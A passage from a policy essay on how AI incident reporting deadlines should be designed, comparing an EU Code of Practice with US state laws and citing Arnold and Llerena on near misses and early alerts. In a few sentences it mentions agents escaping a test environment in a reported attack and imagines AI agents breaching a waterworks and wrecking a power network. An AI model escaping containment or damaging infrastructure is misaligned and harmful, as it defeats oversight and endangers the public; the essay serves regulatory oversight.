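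Their evidence on near misses is also a reason not to give every event the same short deadline. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. If AI were similar, a company with one serious incident a year could have nearly six near misses a week. A periodic summary would suit near misses better than hundreds of urgent reports, and Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting for much of what happens inside laboratories.

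### A very short first alert

The same reasons support an alert within a day or so and the 24-hour early warning in EU cybersecurity law. A few lines take little time to write, and authorities can sometimes prevent further harm before anyone understands the cause.

The main objection is that officials would receive many false alarms and reports with very little detail. False alarms seem manageable for the AI Office. If ten providers each sent two alerts a month and one alert in twenty proved serious, the office would receive 240 alerts a year, about one per working day, of which 12 would be serious. The burden would grow quickly if the reporting duty extended to every company that builds a product on these models.

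Reports with too little detail are a bigger problem. Arnold and Llerena list what policymakers needed to know about the Hugging Face attack, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. No company could answer all of this in a day, so an early alert needs to be followed by a mandatory second report. Even if the attack had been reportable under the state laws, OpenAI could have sent a few sentences and never added anything.

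### One deadline for every incident

A single deadline is easier to follow than deadlines that vary with severity, because staff don't have to decide whether damage is irreversible or whether an injury is serious enough for a particular deadline. A company also gains no time by classifying an incident as less serious. The state laws come close to this design, with one ordinary deadline and one exception for imminent danger to life.

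But a single deadline suits different harms poorly. Fifteen days is far too long to wait for a report after an AI agent has destroyed part of a power network, while two days is very short when a hospital has to explain how a patient was injured. After two days, a provider may have only a complaint to report.

The seriousness of this objection depends on the rest of the rule. New York's 72-hour deadline is workable because the report is short and nearly every incident in its definition is extremely grave. The Code covers events from a single injury to the loss of a power station, and it lists seven kinds of information to report. A deadline short enough for the loss of a power station would produce many incomplete reports about injuries.

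### Graduated windows

The Code gives companies less time to report some harms than others, so a signatory can investigate an injury for two weeks without delaying a report of a stolen model. Staff at the AI Office also know that a report under the two-day deadline probably needs attention first.

With several deadlines, a company may lose time deciding which one applies. Suppose an AI agent shuts down the pumps at a waterworks on Monday. If the pumps are beyond repair and no replacements exist, the report is due on Wednesday. If the agent got in by breaching the waterworks' security, the report is due on Saturday. If the pumps are damaged but repairable, the company may have 15 days. Its lawyers could spend most of Tuesday working out which case applies, because the engineers who could tell them would be busy restoring the water supply.

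Even with a single deadline, a company would still have to classify incidents as reportable or not. The state laws make that decision harder than the Code does. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a company often can't know whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated, and incident reports exist to produce that information.

The AI Office could reduce the time lost by combining the designs. A signatory would send a notice of a few lines within, say, 48 hours of suspecting any serious incident, without first deciding which of the Code's deadlines applies. It would then send the full initial report by the existing deadline. The office would hear about a serious injury 13 days earlier, but about a disruption of critical infrastructure little sooner than now, because that already has a two-day deadline. Arnold and Llerena also propose a simple notice followed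 by a full report, but only where a fast report would interfere with containing the damage.

This would add another report to the many already due. A company that has reported to the AI Office must still report separately in the United States, because the three state laws let developers substitute only a report under equivalent federal rules. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. American officials could then receive an early notice sooner, but the company would still have to file its own report there.
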